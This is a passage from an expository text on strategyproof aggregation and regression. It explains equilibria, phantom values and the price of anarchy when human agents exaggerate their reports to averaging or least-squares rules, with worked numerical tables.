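Aziz and colleagues prove the same result for a wider class of rules, all of which have the same equilibrium outcome as the average. Under each rule, the outcome must be continuous, rise whenever a report rises, and stay within 1 − k/n of any k agents who share a location.

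Rules without the last property lead to other phantoms. Hossain and Shah consider the constant that minimizes the sum of the errors, each raised to a power p greater than 1. By a theorem of Yamamura and Kawasaki, the kth phantom is the value the rule returns when k agents report 1 and the rest report 0. The table shows the result for the true values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Power p | Result if everyone is honest | Phantoms | Result in equilibrium |
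|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 (the average) | 0.40 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium also depends on the limits the designer sets on reports. If the three agents may report anything from 0 to 2, they report 0, 0 and 2, and the average is 2/3 instead of 1/3. With reports up to 3, the agent at 0.9 can get exactly 0.9 by reporting 2.7. Raising the upper limit thus helps whoever wants a high result. A designer who uses the average chooses the phantoms by setting these limits, perhaps without knowing it.

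In the first example, exaggeration raises the sum of squared errors only slightly, from 0.38 for the honest average to 0.393 in equilibrium, compared with 0.50 for the median. With n agents, the equilibrium sum can be n times the optimum, the same worst case as for the evenly spaced phantoms. Economists call the worst ratio between an equilibrium and the optimum the *price of anarchy*. Hossain and Shah show that for one location the price of anarchy grows in proportion to n for every power p, even if only one agent is strategic.

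### Equilibrium in regression

Hossain and Shah extended these results to regression in 2020. Their rules minimize the sum of the errors, each raised to a power p greater than 1, plus a convex regularizer, which covers least squares and ridge regression. All reports must lie between 0 and 1. They prove that every such rule has an equilibrium, that all its equilibria give the same fit, and that some strategyproof rule returns that fit from honest reports.

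Under these rules, an agent's prediction always rises when their own report does. In equilibrium, each agent therefore gets a prediction equal to their true value, reports the maximum of 1 because the prediction is still too low, or reports the minimum of 0 because it is still too high. Each agent has a single best report, which changes continuously with the other reports, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

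Suppose there were two equilibria with different fits. An agent whose prediction is higher in the second can't have a higher report there. If they reported less than 1 in the first, their prediction was already at or above their true value, so in the second it is too high and they report 0. So whenever an agent's prediction changed, their report would either stay the same or move in the opposite direction. This is impossible, because a fit that minimizes these errors has to move in the same direction as the reports.

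Under the strategyproof rule, agents report their true values, and the rule computes the equilibrium and returns its fit. Suppose one agent's report to the original rule is fixed and the others settle into equilibrium. Call that agent's prediction a if the fixed report is 0 and b if it is 1. Hossain and Shah show that as the fixed report varies, the prediction takes every value from a to b and no others. The new rule gives the agent the value in this interval closest to their stated value y, so nobody gains by lying. The prediction is therefore med(y, a, b), the form that every strategyproof regression rule must have, with a and b as the agent's influence bounds.

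The price of anarchy of least squares is therefore also the approximation ratio of a strategyproof rule, so it is directly comparable to the ratio of 3 that leverage weights guarantee for a line. Hossain and Shah show that the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Their example has four agents whose data points lie almost on a line, with features 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1 and true values 0, 0.455, 0.545 and 1.

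| Feature | True value | Error if everyone is honest | Equilibrium report | Error in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.45 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.545 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.054 |

The two middle agents correct an error of half a percent of the scale by reporting the opposite extremes. This tilts the line and makes the errors of the agents at the ends a hundred times larger. The sum of squared errors is then 101 times the optimum, or about 10,000 times if the two middle features are ten times closer together.

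The ratio is so large because the optimum is almost zero. No agent's prediction in this example is off by more than about 5 percent of the scale, and the error shrinks further as the two middle features move closer together. The result shows that least squares in equilibrium has no guarantee relative to the optimum, but not that large absolute errors are common. In the Valencia experiment, where the data were already noisy, lying cost participants about a fifth of their earnings.

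### Using a manipulable rule anyway

A designer who is satisfied with the equilibrium of the average can get the same outcome from a strategyproof rule, the median with evenly spaced phantoms, without anyone having to exaggerate. Nobody has a formula for the regression version, but a designer can often find the equilibrium numerically by letting simulated agents respond to each other in turn.

The average is easy to explain and extends to several projects while keeping the total within the budget. It also minimizes squared error if people are honest, which the Karlsruhe field experiment suggests may be realistic when the stakes are low. Under the median, truth-telling is an equilibrium, but Rollmann points out in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that there are many others, some of them inefficient. If all three club members want a budget of 40 but report 60, the median is 60, and no member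 can change it alone. The average of a single number has no such bad equilibria. In the laboratory, however, inefficient outcomes were no more common under the scaled median than under the average.

Agents rarely have the information they need to reach the equilibrium of a manipulable rule. Suppose the agent at 0.2 in the first example expects both of the others to report 0. The agent's best response is then to report 0.6. If the others actually report 0 and 1, the average is 0.53, which is further from 0.2 than if the agent had reported truthfully.

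Practice may not help much in regression. Hossain and Shah prove that the two middle agents in their example never reach their equilibrium reports if they start from the truth and take turns best-responding. Each move closes only about 4 percent of the remaining gap to equilibrium, so they need about a hundred moves to get within 0.01.

The average also does badly when some agents are honest and others are strategic. Suppose three agents are at 0.4 and one is at 0.6. The average is 0.45 if all four are honest and 0.4 if all four are strategic. If only the agent at 0.6 is strategic, they report 1 and the average rises to 0.55, farther from the three honest agents. The median with evenly spaced phantoms gives 0.4, and the agent at 0.6 can't raise it by reporting 1.
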